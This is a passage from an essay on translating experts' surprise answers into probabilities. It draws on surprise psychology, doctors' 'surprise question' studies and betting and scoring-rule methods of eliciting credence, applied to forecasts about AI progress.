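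Shackle would not have seen this as a defect. He doubted that averages could guide a decision that someone makes only once, and thought that people attend to the most striking gain and loss they can believe in. His measure also works well when nobody can list all the possibilities. If somebody thinks of a new way for AI to develop, an expert can give it zero surprise and leave her other answers alone, whereas to give it a positive probability she would have to take that probability from the others. But this doesn't help a company that has to compare a cost with an average loss.

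### What surprise ratings follow

The best experimental evidence that surprise follows credence comes from a quiz. In *Exploring the Strength of Association between the Components of Emotion Syndromes*, Reisenzein (2000) compared how surprised participants felt at the solutions with how unexpected the solutions should have been, given participants' confidence in their own answers. The correlation within each participant averaged 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Facial expressions matched reported surprise much less closely, with a correlation of 0.46.

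That is a strong result for psychology, but it concerns how consistent each person is with themselves. Two participants could both have perfect correlations even if one gave a 3 to events that the other gave an 8.

In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) asked 446 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs. Participants were 66% confident on average of being within ten pounds, and were right 36% of the time. When they were wrong, each extra point of confidence went with about 0.6 points more surprise on a 100-point scale. In a second study, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The width of the range had almost no relation to surprise, even though a narrower range should mean more confidence and so more surprise at missing. A plain rating of confidence was related to surprise. Surprise may therefore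 be more closely related to how sure people feel than to the probabilities they state.

Other experiments are designed to separate surprise from probability. In a study by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren, participants read about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. One group read that all the runners were bunched together, and the other that Erik was second, far ahead of everyone but the leader. The second group gave him a better chance of winning, 37.4% against 14.1%, yet rated a win as slightly more surprising, at 4.16 against 3.96 on a 5-point scale.

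Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on contrast, or how much more likely some other outcome seemed. In one version of the race the leader was a clear favourite, while in the other the bunch had no favourite. Contrast also explains why a score of 61.3% caused little surprise, since no other score was more likely. Still, the surprise ratings for the two versions differ by only 0.2 points. It is more telling that the ratings hardly changed even though Erik's chances more than doubled.

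Maguire, Maguire and Keane, in *Making Sense of Surprise*, proposed instead that surprise reflects how hard an event is to fit into one's picture of the situation. They asked 84 students about rain the next day. Some descriptions were general ("It rains one day a week"), and others were specific, such as a forecast that high pressure would bring clear, sunny weather. For these two examples, the students gave rain almost the same probability, 15% and 16%, but rated their surprise at 2.6 and 5.2 out of 7, respectively.

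This is probably the clearest demonstration that one credence can go with very different amounts of surprise. A wet day is consistent with rain once a week, but it conflicts with a forecast of sunshine. However, the analysis left out 23 students who had put the chance of rain above 20% in the once-a-week case, where the right answer is one in seven, so the average for this case was low by design. *Investigating the Difference between Surprise and Probability Judgments* (Maguire and Maguire, 2009), an earlier report of the experiment, gives the excluded students' average as 61%. They may have been answering a question about surprise when asked for a probability.

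### The effect of an explanation

If surprise depends on how easily people can fit an event into their picture of a situation, explaining the event should reduce surprise. Maguire and colleagues tested this with 16 everyday stories. In one, Anna sets her alarm for 7 a.m. before a job interview, and it fails to ring. Across the stories, 52 students rated their surprise at these outcomes at 4.95 out of 7 on average. When the story included a cause, such as a power cut in the night, the average fell to 4.46. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as Anna having slept well, made no difference.

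In the next experiment, with 95 students, it mattered who supplied the explanation. Students who only read the unexpected outcomes rated them at 5.01. Those who first had to write down an explanation rated them at 4.84, which was not reliably different. A third group read the most common of those explanations as part of the outcome ("The batteries in the alarm clock ran out and…") and gave 3.97. Maguire and colleagues think that being told the cause removes the uncertainty people still have when they only guess at it.

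Foster and Keane develop this idea in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, arguing that surprise is a sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. On this view, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because she was old and in declining health, while his death was hard to explain. In eight experiments, they found that difficulty of explanation was the best predictor of surprise. For example, people reported more surprise when they had to find several explanations rather than one.

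Reisenzein and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive for the theory that surprise depends on how hard an event is to explain. Wins on a slot machine all have the same explanation, chance, yet people find the rarer ones more surprising. In another study, children had much more trouble than adults explaining an unexpected change, but were no more surprised by it. And an explanation may reduce surprise by making the event seem more probable, in which case surprise would still depend on how probable the event seems.

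There is some support for that last suggestion. When Maguire and colleagues asked another group for probabilities, the average estimate for the unexpected outcomes rose from 15.2% to 24.2% once a cause was included. This is a mistake, since the alarm can't be more likely to fail because of a power cut than to fail for any reason. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and people make it with many kinds of detailed story. So asking for a number does not by itself prevent a persuasive explanation from distorting people's estimates.

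### A good story and a low credence

An AI expert can be in the same position as the students who read about the power cut. Suppose she can describe how a model could finish a four-week software project by the end of 2027. Five things have to happen: developers train models on longer tasks, the models learn to keep reliable notes, they get better at catching their own mistakes, running them becomes cheaper, and companies give them access to the tools they need. She gives each a 60% chance. None of them would surprise her, and the story is coherent. If the steps are independent and there is no other route, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

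If asked whether the finished project would surprise her, she might well say "not really", which a listener could easily take to mean a 40% chance. Her answer would be correct under Shackle's rules, because they treat a project made up of five unsurprising steps as unsurprising too.

How often this happens with real experts is unknown. The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers judging things like rain and alarm clocks, not researchers judging their own field. The results also suggest that an explanation included in the question may matter more than one the expert comes up with. An interviewer who asks "Would you be surprised if better training on long tasks let a model finish a four-week project?" has already supplied an explanation. It is safer to ask about the event alone first, and then about how it might happen.

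The opposite error is also possible. An expert might use a base rate to estimate a 60% chance that AI models will reach near-perfect scores on the next test suite. If she can't imagine how a model would solve the test problems, she may still say that success would surprise her.

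## What doctors' answers to the surprise question show

Medicine has the best data on how experts answer surprise questions. Doctors in many countries ask themselves, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within 12 months?" If the answer is no, they consider palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering and prepare for the end of life. Deaths are easy to count, so researchers can check the answers a year later. They can also ask doctors to estimate the patient's chance of dying as a percentage, and find the percentage at which "surprised" changes to "not surprised".

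### Measuring the threshold

White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021), in *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, recruited general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in six European countries. Their results cover the 250 who completed at least 15 of 20 written cases, nearly all of whom completed all 20. Each case described an invented patient with a common condition, such as cancer, heart failure or dementia. The GPs said whether the patient's death within 12 months would surprise them, whether survival would, and how probable death was, from 0% to 100%.

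To find a GP's surprise threshold, the researchers ordered the cases by the probabilities the GP had given. The threshold is the probability above which every answer was "not surprised". The range of inconsistency runs from the lowest probability at which the GP answered "not surprised" to the threshold. The study's protocol, *An online international comparison of thresholds for triggering a negative response* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2019), gives three imaginary examples. One GP switches cleanly at 60%, so the threshold is 60% and the range is zero. Another has the same threshold but also answered "not surprised" once at 30%, so the range is 30 points. The third answers inconsistently from 10% to 95%, so the threshold is 95% and the range is 85 points.

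Among the real GPs, the mean threshold was 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points. The median was 50%, and the middle half of thresholds fell between 30% and 65%. The mean range of inconsistency was 17 points. About 45% of the GPs were fully consistent, meaning they switched only once.

| Country | GPs | Mean threshold | Median threshold | Mean range of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
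| Belgium (Flanders) | 33 | 45.2% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| Germany | 18 | 50.3% | 50% | 15.0 points |
| Italy | 97 | 57.0% | 50% | 20.4 points |
| Netherlands | 30 | 40.6% | 35% | 16.5 points |
| Switzerland | 11 | 48.2% | 50% | 15.9 points |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 45.2% | 40% | 14.3 points |
| All (one GP gave no country) | 250 | 49.8% | 50% | 17.0 points |

Italy's threshold was significantly higher than the others', while the ranges of inconsistency did not differ reliably between countries. So many of the GPs were Italian that they raise the overall mean, which would be about 45% without them. Habits of talking about death may explain some of the difference, but so may translation or how each country's team recruited volunteers. Knowing a doctor's country would not help much in predicting their threshold, because the highest and lowest national means are 16 points apart and the standard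 deviation within each country is about 19 points or more.

The method also tends to push thresholds up. A GP who gives nineteen sensible answers and then says "surprised" about a patient with a 90% chance of dying gets a threshold above 90%. The answers to individual cases suggest a lower switching point. For a patient whose average estimated chance of dying was 25%, a fifth of the GPs answered "not surprised". Just over half did at an average of 38%, and more than three-quarters did at 49%, so the typical GP probably switched at around 40%. Very few said they would be surprised by a death they thought likely. For a patient with an average estimate of 71%, only 3% answered "surprised".

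Even a threshold of 40% is far above the 2% and 15% used in the $1 million precaution example for two people who would both "be surprised". Many of these doctors would have been surprised by a death they had given a one-in-three chance. On these figures, the answer "surprised" is about as coarse as the "Unlikely (<50% chance)" box in Anthropic's staff survey, and the cut-off varies from person to person.

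The exact numbers may not be reliable. White and colleagues recruited fewer than the 600 GPs they had planned for, and many came through networks with an interest in palliative care. The GPs also gave their percentage soon after saying whether they would be surprised, so some may have picked a number to match their answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The patients were invented, so nobody can check whether the percentages were accurate.

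### What the answers mean for real patients

White and colleagues wanted someone to repeat the work with real patients and an agreed definition of surprise. There is a large body of research on real patients, but it compares the surprise answers with deaths and leaves out the doctors' own percentage estimates.

Two figures summarise such comparisons. Sensitivity is the share of patients who died for whom the doctor had answered "not surprised". Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the doctor had answered "surprised". *The utility of the surprise question* (van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 59 studies with 88,268 answers and estimated a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 74.0%. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 groups with 68,829 patients and estimated both at 69%. The two reviews share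 many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. Results also varied widely between studies, with sensitivity ranging from 12.5% to 100% in the 2022 review.

Neither figure gives the chance that a particular patient will die. For that one also needs the base rate, here the share of all such patients who die within the year. Take 1,000 patients of whom 5% die, and use van Lummel and colleagues' estimates:

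- 50 patients die, and the doctors had answered "not surprised" for 71.4% of them, or about 36.
- 950 patients survive, and the doctors had answered "not surprised" for 26% of them, or 247.
- So of 283 "not surprised" patients, 36 die, which is about 13%.

Now suppose that 25% of the patients die. The doctors answer "not surprised" for 179 of the 250 who die and for 195 of the 750 who survive, so about 48% of the patients who get that answer die (179 of 374). In the other case the figure was 13%, although the doctors were equally skilled.

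The risk of death that goes with the answer "surprised" also varies. Patients whose doctors would be surprised by their death have a 2% chance of dying when 5% of all patients in the group die, and an 11% chance when 25% do. A company that should buy its precaution when the risk is above 5% would make the wrong choice in one of these cases if it treated both answers alike.

Real groups of patients differ at least this much. In a Dutch general practice, 2 of 131 older patients died after their GPs said death would be surprising. Among 867 patients with advanced cancer in *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality*, 18% died after the same answer.

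The calculation simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed while the death rate changes. Gupta and colleagues found that doctors answer "not surprised" more readily when death is common. In studies where more than 23% of patients died, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 56%. Where fewer than 14% died, the figures were 62% and 74%. Doctors seem to adjust their threshold, or their estimates, to the patients they are seeing.

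Davis (2024), in *The Surprise Question*, prefers likelihood ratios, which separate the information in the answer from the base rate. A likelihood ratio is the number by which an answer multiplies the odds of death. For "not surprised" it is 0.714 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.7, and for "surprised" it is 0.286 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.39. If 5% of patients die, the odds start at 1 to 19, and "not surprised" raises them to roughly 1 to 7, which matches the 13% given earlier. Davis classes ratios between 2 and 5, or between 0.2 and 0.5, as weak evidence. A doctor's answer is therefore useful, but it should only modestly change an estimate based on the base rate alone.

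### When doctors disagree

Two doctors can answer differently about the same patient because they disagree about the patient's chances or because they have different thresholds for surprise. Yarnell, Jewell and colleagues (2021), in *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, put the question to 30 pairs of doctors about 546 patients in seven Ontario hospitals. Each pair was a fully qualified physician and a trainee looking after the same patients, and neither knew the other's answer.

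The pairs agreed on 406 patients, or about three-quarters. The qualified physicians answered "not surprised" for 67% of patients and the trainees for 58%, so they would have agreed about 53% of the time even if they had given those answers at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that the pairs closed. It was 0.46, or 0.54 after Yarnell and colleagues accounted for each pair judging many patients. Both values are conventionally considered moderate agreement.

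The estimated chance of death was 57% when both doctors in a pair answered "not surprised" and 8% when both answered "surprised". An interviewer who can ask two experts should probably do so, even with a question this crude.

In *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, Gerlach, Weber and Schmidtmann (2025) followed 672 outpatients at a German cancer clinic. Accuracy again depended on which physician answered, but not reliably on the patient's age, sex or type of disease. One physician's answers matched the outcome for 74 of 79 patients. Overall, the physicians were right about 570 patients, but answering "surprised" every time would have been right for 567, because most patients survived. A high rate of correct answers is therefore a poor guide to how much the doctors knew. A more useful measure is the difference in death rates: 52% of patients died when the physician had answered "not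 surprised", against 11% of the others.

Doctors' thresholds, or something that acts like them, can differ far more than White and colleagues' national averages suggest. Gerlach and colleagues' patients included 512 with blood cancers, of whom 10% died within the year. The physicians answered "not surprised" for only 6% of the 512. *Screening with the double surprise question to predict deterioration and death* (Veldhoven, Nutma and colleagues, 2019) studied 292 patients aged 75 or over in a Dutch practice. About the same share died (9%), but the practice's two GPs answered "not surprised" for 55% of the patients. Among patients whose doctors answered "not surprised", 39% died in the blood cancer group and 15% in the Dutch practice.

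The Dutch result is hard to reconcile with the written cases, where the average threshold for Dutch GPs was about 40%. If the two GPs had answered "not surprised" only about patients to whom they gave at least a 40% chance of dying, and their estimates were accurate on average, we would expect at least 64 of those 161 patients to have died. Only 24 did. Either the two GPs greatly overestimated the danger, or with real patients they were unsurprised by much lower probabilities than GPs reading invented cases. They gave no percentages, so we can't tell which from the deaths alone.

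### Asking about survival as well

The Dutch study also used a double surprise question, which pairs a question about an event with one about its absence. After answering "not surprised" about a patient's death, the two GPs asked themselves, "Would I be surprised if this patient were still alive after 12 months?" They did this for all 161 such patients, sealed the answers in an envelope and did not use them in planning care. The whole exercise covered 292 patients and took them about three hours.

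Gupta and colleagues' review includes the counts from another Dutch study, which Ermers and colleagues published in 2021, of 379 outpatients with cancer. Together the two studies look like this:

| Would death be surprising? | Would survival be surprising? | Older patients who died (Veldhoven and colleagues) | Cancer patients who died (Ermers and colleagues, in Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
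| Yes | Not asked | 2 of 131 (2%) | 15 of 191 (8%) |
| No | No | 14 of 139 (10%) | 42 of 105 (40%) |
| No | Yes | 10 of 22 (45%) | 61 of 83 (73%) |

In both studies the question about survival sorted the "not surprised" patients into groups with very different death rates. This helps a busy practice, since 22 patients are easier to look after than 161. But most of the older patients who went on to die, 14 of the 24, were among those whose survival would not have surprised the GPs. The GPs' wording was also still stronger than the death rate justified. They said they would be surprised to find any of the 22 alive a year later, and 12 of them were.

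For the 139 patients in the large middle group, neither death nor survival would have surprised the GPs. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or less. If surprise at least roughly follows probability, and the GPs used the same threshold for both outcomes, that threshold was at most 50% for each of these patients. Given the size of the group, it was probably well below 50%. This supports the idea that the GPs' threshold was low, though they may also have overestimated the danger.

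Doctors who read the same patient description do not always give the same answers. Weijers, Veldhoven and colleagues (2018), in *Adding a second surprise question triggers general practitioners to increase the thoroughness*, gave nine Dutch GPs four written cases and asked whether the patient's death would surprise them and whether survival would. For a patient with terminal pancreatic cancer, all nine said they would be surprised by survival but not by death. Eight of the GPs answered for a younger patient newly diagnosed with colon cancer that had spread. Three would have been surprised by death, two by survival, and three by neither.

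The study's title overstates its results. Weijers and colleagues scored the GPs' written care plans out of 21 points for thoroughness. GPs who would have been surprised by a patient's survival tended to write fuller plans, but this could be because they thought the patient was sicker. Comparing GPs who received different questions is a fairer test. Those who received both questions averaged 3.6 points, those who received only the question about death averaged 4.6, and those who received neither averaged 4.5. Each group had only nine or ten GPs, so these differences may well be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding the question about survival improved the plans.

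### A prompt rather than a forecast

Some experts on the surprise question think that checking doctors' answers against deaths misses its purpose. The physician Joanne Lynn and her colleagues proposed the question to find patients who might benefit from palliative care. When researchers tested how well it predicted death among older people in hospital, Lynn objected in a letter, *Response to “The Surprise Question in Older Hospitalized Patients”* (2022). She argued that what matters is whether the patient is in "a precarious balance", so that a small upset could lead to death. A frail man who survives the winter because he did not catch flu was in that position all along. His doctor was right to say that his death would not be a surprise, and to ask him what treatment he would want.

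Gupta and colleagues explain the wording in a similar way. Doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and the question counters this by making them consider whether death is possible rather than likely. The threshold for saying that death is possible should be low, so the question should produce many false alarms. That is tolerable if a false alarm does little harm, and van Lummel and colleagues note that planning for the end of life too early does not seem to be harmful.

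This is a good defence, though it has limits. Structured palliative care for half of a practice's older patients takes far more resources than a conversation with each of them, which is why Veldhoven and colleagues added the question about survival. A GP in Weijers and colleagues' study said that "for anyone over 85, this could be their last year", but did not intend to start palliative care for all of them. In *Response to the Letter to the Editor* (2022), the researchers whom Lynn had criticised accepted her account of the question's purpose. They still wanted to know how well it predicted death, because planning matters most for patients in their last year.

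If "not surprised" means that death is possible, as the defence holds, then the answer should not be read as an estimate of how likely death is. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, a review of how oncologists make predictions, treats "how long?" and "how likely?" as the two usual forms of prediction, and describes the surprise question as a prompt for introspection instead.

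Using the answers as prompts also makes their accuracy harder to check. A doctor who answers "not surprised" may then discuss whether the patient wants further aggressive treatment, and some patients will decline it and die sooner. Van Lummel and colleagues warn that this could make the question look more accurate than it is. The sealed envelope in the Dutch practice was a sensible protection against this.

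### How far this carries over to AI

Doctors answer the question about many patients, often with familiar diseases, and records show how often such patients die. An AI expert who considers whether a model will finish a four-week software project by the end of 2027 has no such records, and the deadline will pass only once. Researchers also can't easily work out a sensitivity for AI experts, because few of their forecasts have known outcomes, and those outcomes, unlike most patients', are not independent. One unexpectedly good model could make dozens of claims come true in the same month.

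Doctors should also have an advantage in feedback, but it may be smaller than it seems. Yarnell and colleagues searched hospital records and obituaries, and at most of their hospitals they also telephoned patients, but they could find out what had happened to only 76% of the patients after a year. The doctors presumably knew less. The trainees in that study had typically finished medical school two years earlier and the qualified physicians 13 years earlier, yet the trainees' answers predicted death about as well as the physicians' did. Gupta and colleagues concluded that more experienced doctors do better, but only a few studies compared them directly with less experienced ones.

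So applying the 50% or 40% figure to AI researchers would be a mistake. Doctors' thresholds appear to differ between invented patients and real ones, and their answers can also reflect how willing they are to refer people to palliative care. Other things will influence an AI researcher's answer, such as what colleagues would think.

The variation among doctors is a safer finding to apply to AI experts. White and colleagues' GPs shared a profession, read the same 20 descriptions and answered a question that most of them had used before. Their thresholds still varied widely, and more than half of the GPs contradicted themselves across those 20 cases. AI experts have less training in common and less practice with the question, so there is little reason to expect their answers to be more uniform.

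A researcher could use White and colleagues' method to measure each AI expert's threshold for surprise without knowing any outcomes. They could write 20 claims about what AI models will do by the end of 2027, some easy and some far-fetched, and ask experts whether each would surprise them if it came true and what percentage chance they give it. The protocol allowed GPs about half an hour for a similar task. An expert's threshold is needed to turn their later surprise answers into even a rough range of probabilities.

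## How a bet turns a belief into a number

In a bet, the price is the threshold, and both sides know it before anyone answers. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that bets could measure how strongly a person believes something. The mathematician de Finetti built a theory of probability on the same idea in *La prévision* (1937).

Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if an AI model completes the four-week software project by 31 December 2027, and nothing otherwise. On the betting account, an expert's credence is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 20 cents, her credence is 20%.

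The textbook chapter *Probabilism* compares measuring a belief with a bet to weighing an object. A lump of iron doesn't contain a number, but people can assign it one by putting it on a balance and adding standard weights until the two sides are level. In a bet, the price in cents plays the role of the weights. The expert buys the bet when the price is low and sells it when the price is high, and the price at which she has no preference between buying and selling is the measure of her belief.

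### From price to odds

Write *p* for the expert's credence and *q* for the price of the ticket in dollars. If she buys, she gains 1 − *q* with probability *p* and loses *q* with probability 1 − *p*:

expected gain from buying = *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*

She should therefore buy when her credence is above the price. The seller's expected gain is *q* − *p*, so she should sell when her credence is below the price. With a credence of 20%, she expects to make 5 cents by buying at 15 cents and 10 cents by selling at 30 cents.

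Buying a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if the event happens is the same as betting on the event at 4 to 1 against, since the possible profit of 80 cents is four times the stake. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives the general rule: odds of *m* to *n* in favour of an event correspond to a probability of *m*/(*m* + *n*). So 19 to 1 against, which is 1 to 19 in favour, is 5%, and 99 to 1 against is 1%. People can easily misread 4 to 1 against as "one in four", or 25%, when it is 20%, but the same mistake makes little difference at long odds.

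The derivation assumes that the expert cares only about her average gain in money, which is untrue of anyone who dislikes risk.

### Prices that lose money for certain

An expert may name prices that are inconsistent with each other. She might offer one colleague 30 cents for the ticket, and offer another 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if no model finishes the project in time. Someone who sold her both would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whatever happened. Gamblers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. To avoid this one, the expert needs prices for the two tickets that add up to $1.

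Anyone who priced tickets by Shackle's "or" rule for surprise would have the same trouble. An expert following it might value a ticket on an American company finishing first at 6 cents, one on a European company at 1 cent, and a ticket on either at 6 cents. She would then buy the first two for 7 cents and sell the third for 6. Any payout she received would go straight to the buyer of the third ticket, leaving her a cent poorer. Only a price of 7 cents for "either" avoids this, which is the addition rule of probability. (Shackle did not mean his degrees of surprise to serve as prices.)

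If a person's betting prices break any of the basic rules of probability, someone can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

This may not make the first expert irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that she can refuse to bet, that she may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit her, and that the same prices would guarantee her a profit if she and the other party swapped sides on every bet.

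Ramsey's remark avoids these difficulties. He observed that a person with such prices would choose differently depending on the wording of the same offer, "which would be absurd".

An interviewer has good reason to check whether an expert's prices are consistent. If two prices conflict, the interviewer can show her both and ask which she wants to change. Surprise answers are harder to check. An expert who says that both success and failure would surprise her sounds inconsistent, but she isn't if she thinks each is 50% likely and is surprised by any outcome she thought less than 60% likely. Consistent prices may still be badly wrong, as 90 cents for success and 10 cents for failure would be if success were unlikely.

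### What one bet shows

An expert who buys the ticket at 20 cents shows that her credence is at least 20%, but it could be 21% or 95%. If she sells at 20 cents, her credence is at most 20%.

A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price would be happy to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later developed a theory in which a person's buying and selling prices can differ. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains that the highest price at which a person would buy is their lower probability for the event, and the lowest price at which they would sell is their upper probability. They have a single fair price only if the two are equal.

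Suppose the expert would pay up to 10 cents for the bet and would sell it for 30 cents or more, but would do neither at prices in between. Her answers give an interval from 10% to 30%. That is enough for the company with the $1 million precaution and the $20 million loss to decide, because the whole interval is above its 5% threshold. If the precaution cost $4 million, the threshold would be 20%, which is inside the interval, so the company would need to know more.

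The gap may mean that she has a credence of 20% and wants a profit margin to make betting worthwhile, or that she has no exact credence. Her refusals alone can't show which. They do show that she isn't simply indifferent, because someone indifferent about buying at 20 cents would buy at 19, and she still wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) takes this distinction from the philosopher Mark Kaplan.

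The philosopher Adam Elga thinks such gaps lead to bad choices. Suppose an interviewer offers to sell the expert the ticket at 15 cents, and then offers to buy one from her at 25 cents. Both prices fall in her gap, so she may turn down both offers, although accepting both would have earned her 10 cents for certain. One reply is that a sensible rule for making decisions with imprecise credences would forbid turning down both. Another is that a problem with her choices need not be a problem with her beliefs. Either way, the interviewer has no reason to force her to name a single price, since she might make one up.

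### A surprise answer as a bet at unstated odds

If surprise depends only on probability, an expert has some threshold *t*, and events they consider less likely than *t* would surprise them. "I would not be surprised" then gives the same information as buying the ticket at a price of *t*, and "I would be surprised" gives the same information as selling it at that price. Unlike the price in an actual bet, though, *t* is unstated.

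| Response | What it shows about credence *p* |
|---|---|
| Buys the ticket at 20 cents | *p* is at least 20% |
| Sells the ticket at 20 cents | *p* is at most 20% |
| Would not be surprised by success | *p* is at least *t* |
| Would be surprised by success | *p* is below *t* |
| Would not be surprised by success or by failure | *p* is between *t* and 1 − *t* |

The double surprise question in the last row gives an interval, much as a pair of buying and selling prices does, but the width of the interval depends on *t*. It runs from 15% to 85% if *t* is 15%, and only from 40% to 60% if *t* is 40%.

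A listener who knows roughly where the expert's threshold for surprise lies can still learn something. Suppose it is between 5% and 40%. "I would be surprised" then shows only that the expert's credence is below 40%, since the threshold could be that high, and "I would not be surprised" shows only that it is at least 5%, since the threshold could be that low. The company that needed a credence of at least 5% to justify the precaution could have acted on "I would not be surprised". It heard "I would be surprised" instead, which left open whether the credence was above or below 5%.

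A twenty-cent bet has the same price every time, but the threshold for surprise can change from one question to the next without anyone noticing. More than half of the GPs in White and colleagues' study answered in ways that no fixed threshold could explain. In Maguire and colleagues' experiment, students gave rain nearly the same probability in two situations but were twice as surprised by it in one of them.

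A surprise question, however, needs no stake and nobody to take the other side, and it avoids some of the distortions of betting. An interviewer could also state the threshold by asking, "Would you be surprised, in the sense that you would sell this ticket for 10 cents?", but that is already an offer to bet.

### Repeated offers and the wheel

The simplest way to narrow the interval is to make more offers. If the expert sells at 50 cents, the interviewer tries 25. If she sells again, the next price is 12.5 cents. Each answer halves the interval, so five are enough to place a credence of 20% between about 19% and 22%. If there is a gap between her buying and selling prices, she will at some point refuse to do either, and the method can't narrow the interval further.

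When real money is at stake, an expert who sees the price improve whenever she refuses has a reason to hold out. One remedy, which economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, is to have her name her price first and then draw another price at random. She buys the bet at the random price if it is lower than hers and sells at that price if it is higher. Her answer determines only whether she buys or sells, so misstating it can't get her a better deal.

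Staël von Holstein and Matheson, decision analysts who wrote their manual for the US defence research agency, preferred using a wheel to asking for prices. The wheel has a blue sector and an orange one, and the interviewer can change their sizes. The expert chooses between two ways of winning the same prize, say $100. She can bet on an AI model completing the project, or on the wheel stopping with its pointer in the orange sector. She might choose the project when 5% of the wheel is orange, and the wheel when 60% is. The interviewer starts with easy choices like these, then adjusts the sectors until she has no preference. If 20% of the wheel is orange at that point, her credence is 20%.

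Because the prize is the same either way, her feelings about money or risk matter much less. Both prizes should also arrive on the same day, or she may choose the wheel to avoid waiting until 2027. The wheel shows the chance of failure next to the chance of success, and she never has to name a number. Staël von Holstein and Matheson found that most people had difficulty giving probabilities directly, and that many who preferred that method had little confidence in their first answers when they looked back on them later.

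The wheel works best for probabilities between 10% and 90%, because people can't easily compare very thin sectors. The company's 5% is below that range. For small chances, the manual suggests using familiar events instead, such as ten heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. For 5%, the event could be rolling a particular number on a 20-sided die.

When the question is about a date, the interviewer can fix the date and ask how likely success is by then, such as by the end of 2027, or fix the chance and ask by what date success is as likely as a 20% spin. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment on this choice for uncertain quantities in general. Fixing the quantity and asking for the probability gave slightly but consistently better results and took a little less time, and most participants preferred it.

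### Scoring rules

De Finetti came to prefer another method, in which the expert states a probability and later receives a penalty that depends on what happened. The rule that sets the penalty is called a scoring rule, and it is proper if reporting one's true credence gives the lowest expected penalty.

The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the squared distance between the reported probability *r* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert whose true credence is *p* expects a penalty of

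*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report does not affect the second term, *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when *r* = *p*. She therefore minimises her expected penalty by reporting her true credence.

Take an expert with a credence of 20% who wants to sound sceptical and reports 5%:

- Reporting 20%, she expects 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.
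- Reporting 5%, she expects 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1805 + 0.002 = 0.1825.

The difference is 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 gap between her report and her credence. In the random-price method, this loss arises because claiming a price of 5 cents would make her sell at every price between 5 and 20 cents, and she would expect to lose money on each of those sales.

The incentive to report honestly is small. If someone paid her $100 minus $100 times her penalty, she would expect $84.00 for the honest report and $81.75 for the dishonest one. By her own estimate, the dishonest report has an 80% chance of scoring better, because it does so whenever the event doesn't happen. The advantage of honesty therefore shows only over many forecasts.

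Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, without the square, this expert would expect 0.32 for reporting 20% and only 0.2 for reporting 0%, so she would do better to claim that success was impossible.

Surprisal is also a proper score. If the model completes the project, the expert's penalty is 2.3 bits if they said 20% and 4.3 bits if they said 5%.

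### Four kinds of bet

In a real-money bet between two people, the agreed price bounds both their credences. If one pays the other 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 on success, the buyer's credence is at least 20% and the seller's is at most 20%. They may nearly agree, or the buyer may think success is almost certain while the seller thinks it is almost impossible.

In a hypothetical bet, the expert pays nothing and only says which odds would give neither side an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives several reasons to prefer hypothetical bets to real ones. Placing a real bet can change the odds. A large bet on sleeping well might keep someone awake, and an engineer who bets on her own company's model might work harder on it. Some winnings are also worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that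 would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Winnings from a bet on AI destroying humanity would be just as useless. A hypothetical bet avoids both problems, but the expert loses nothing by answering carelessly.

In a reputation bet, people stake their standing, perhaps with a token sum attached. The panellist who was "quite confident" that no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas was making something like a reputation bet. But standing has no unit, so nobody can work out a probability from what the parties risked unless they also state odds.

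A prediction market lets many people trade tickets like the one on the software project. The price reflects all the traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who bring more money, and may not match any one trader's credence. If half the money belongs to people who think success is 5% likely and half to people who think it is 35% likely, the price may settle near 20 cents, even though none of them thinks success is 20% likely.

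### Terms, dates and records

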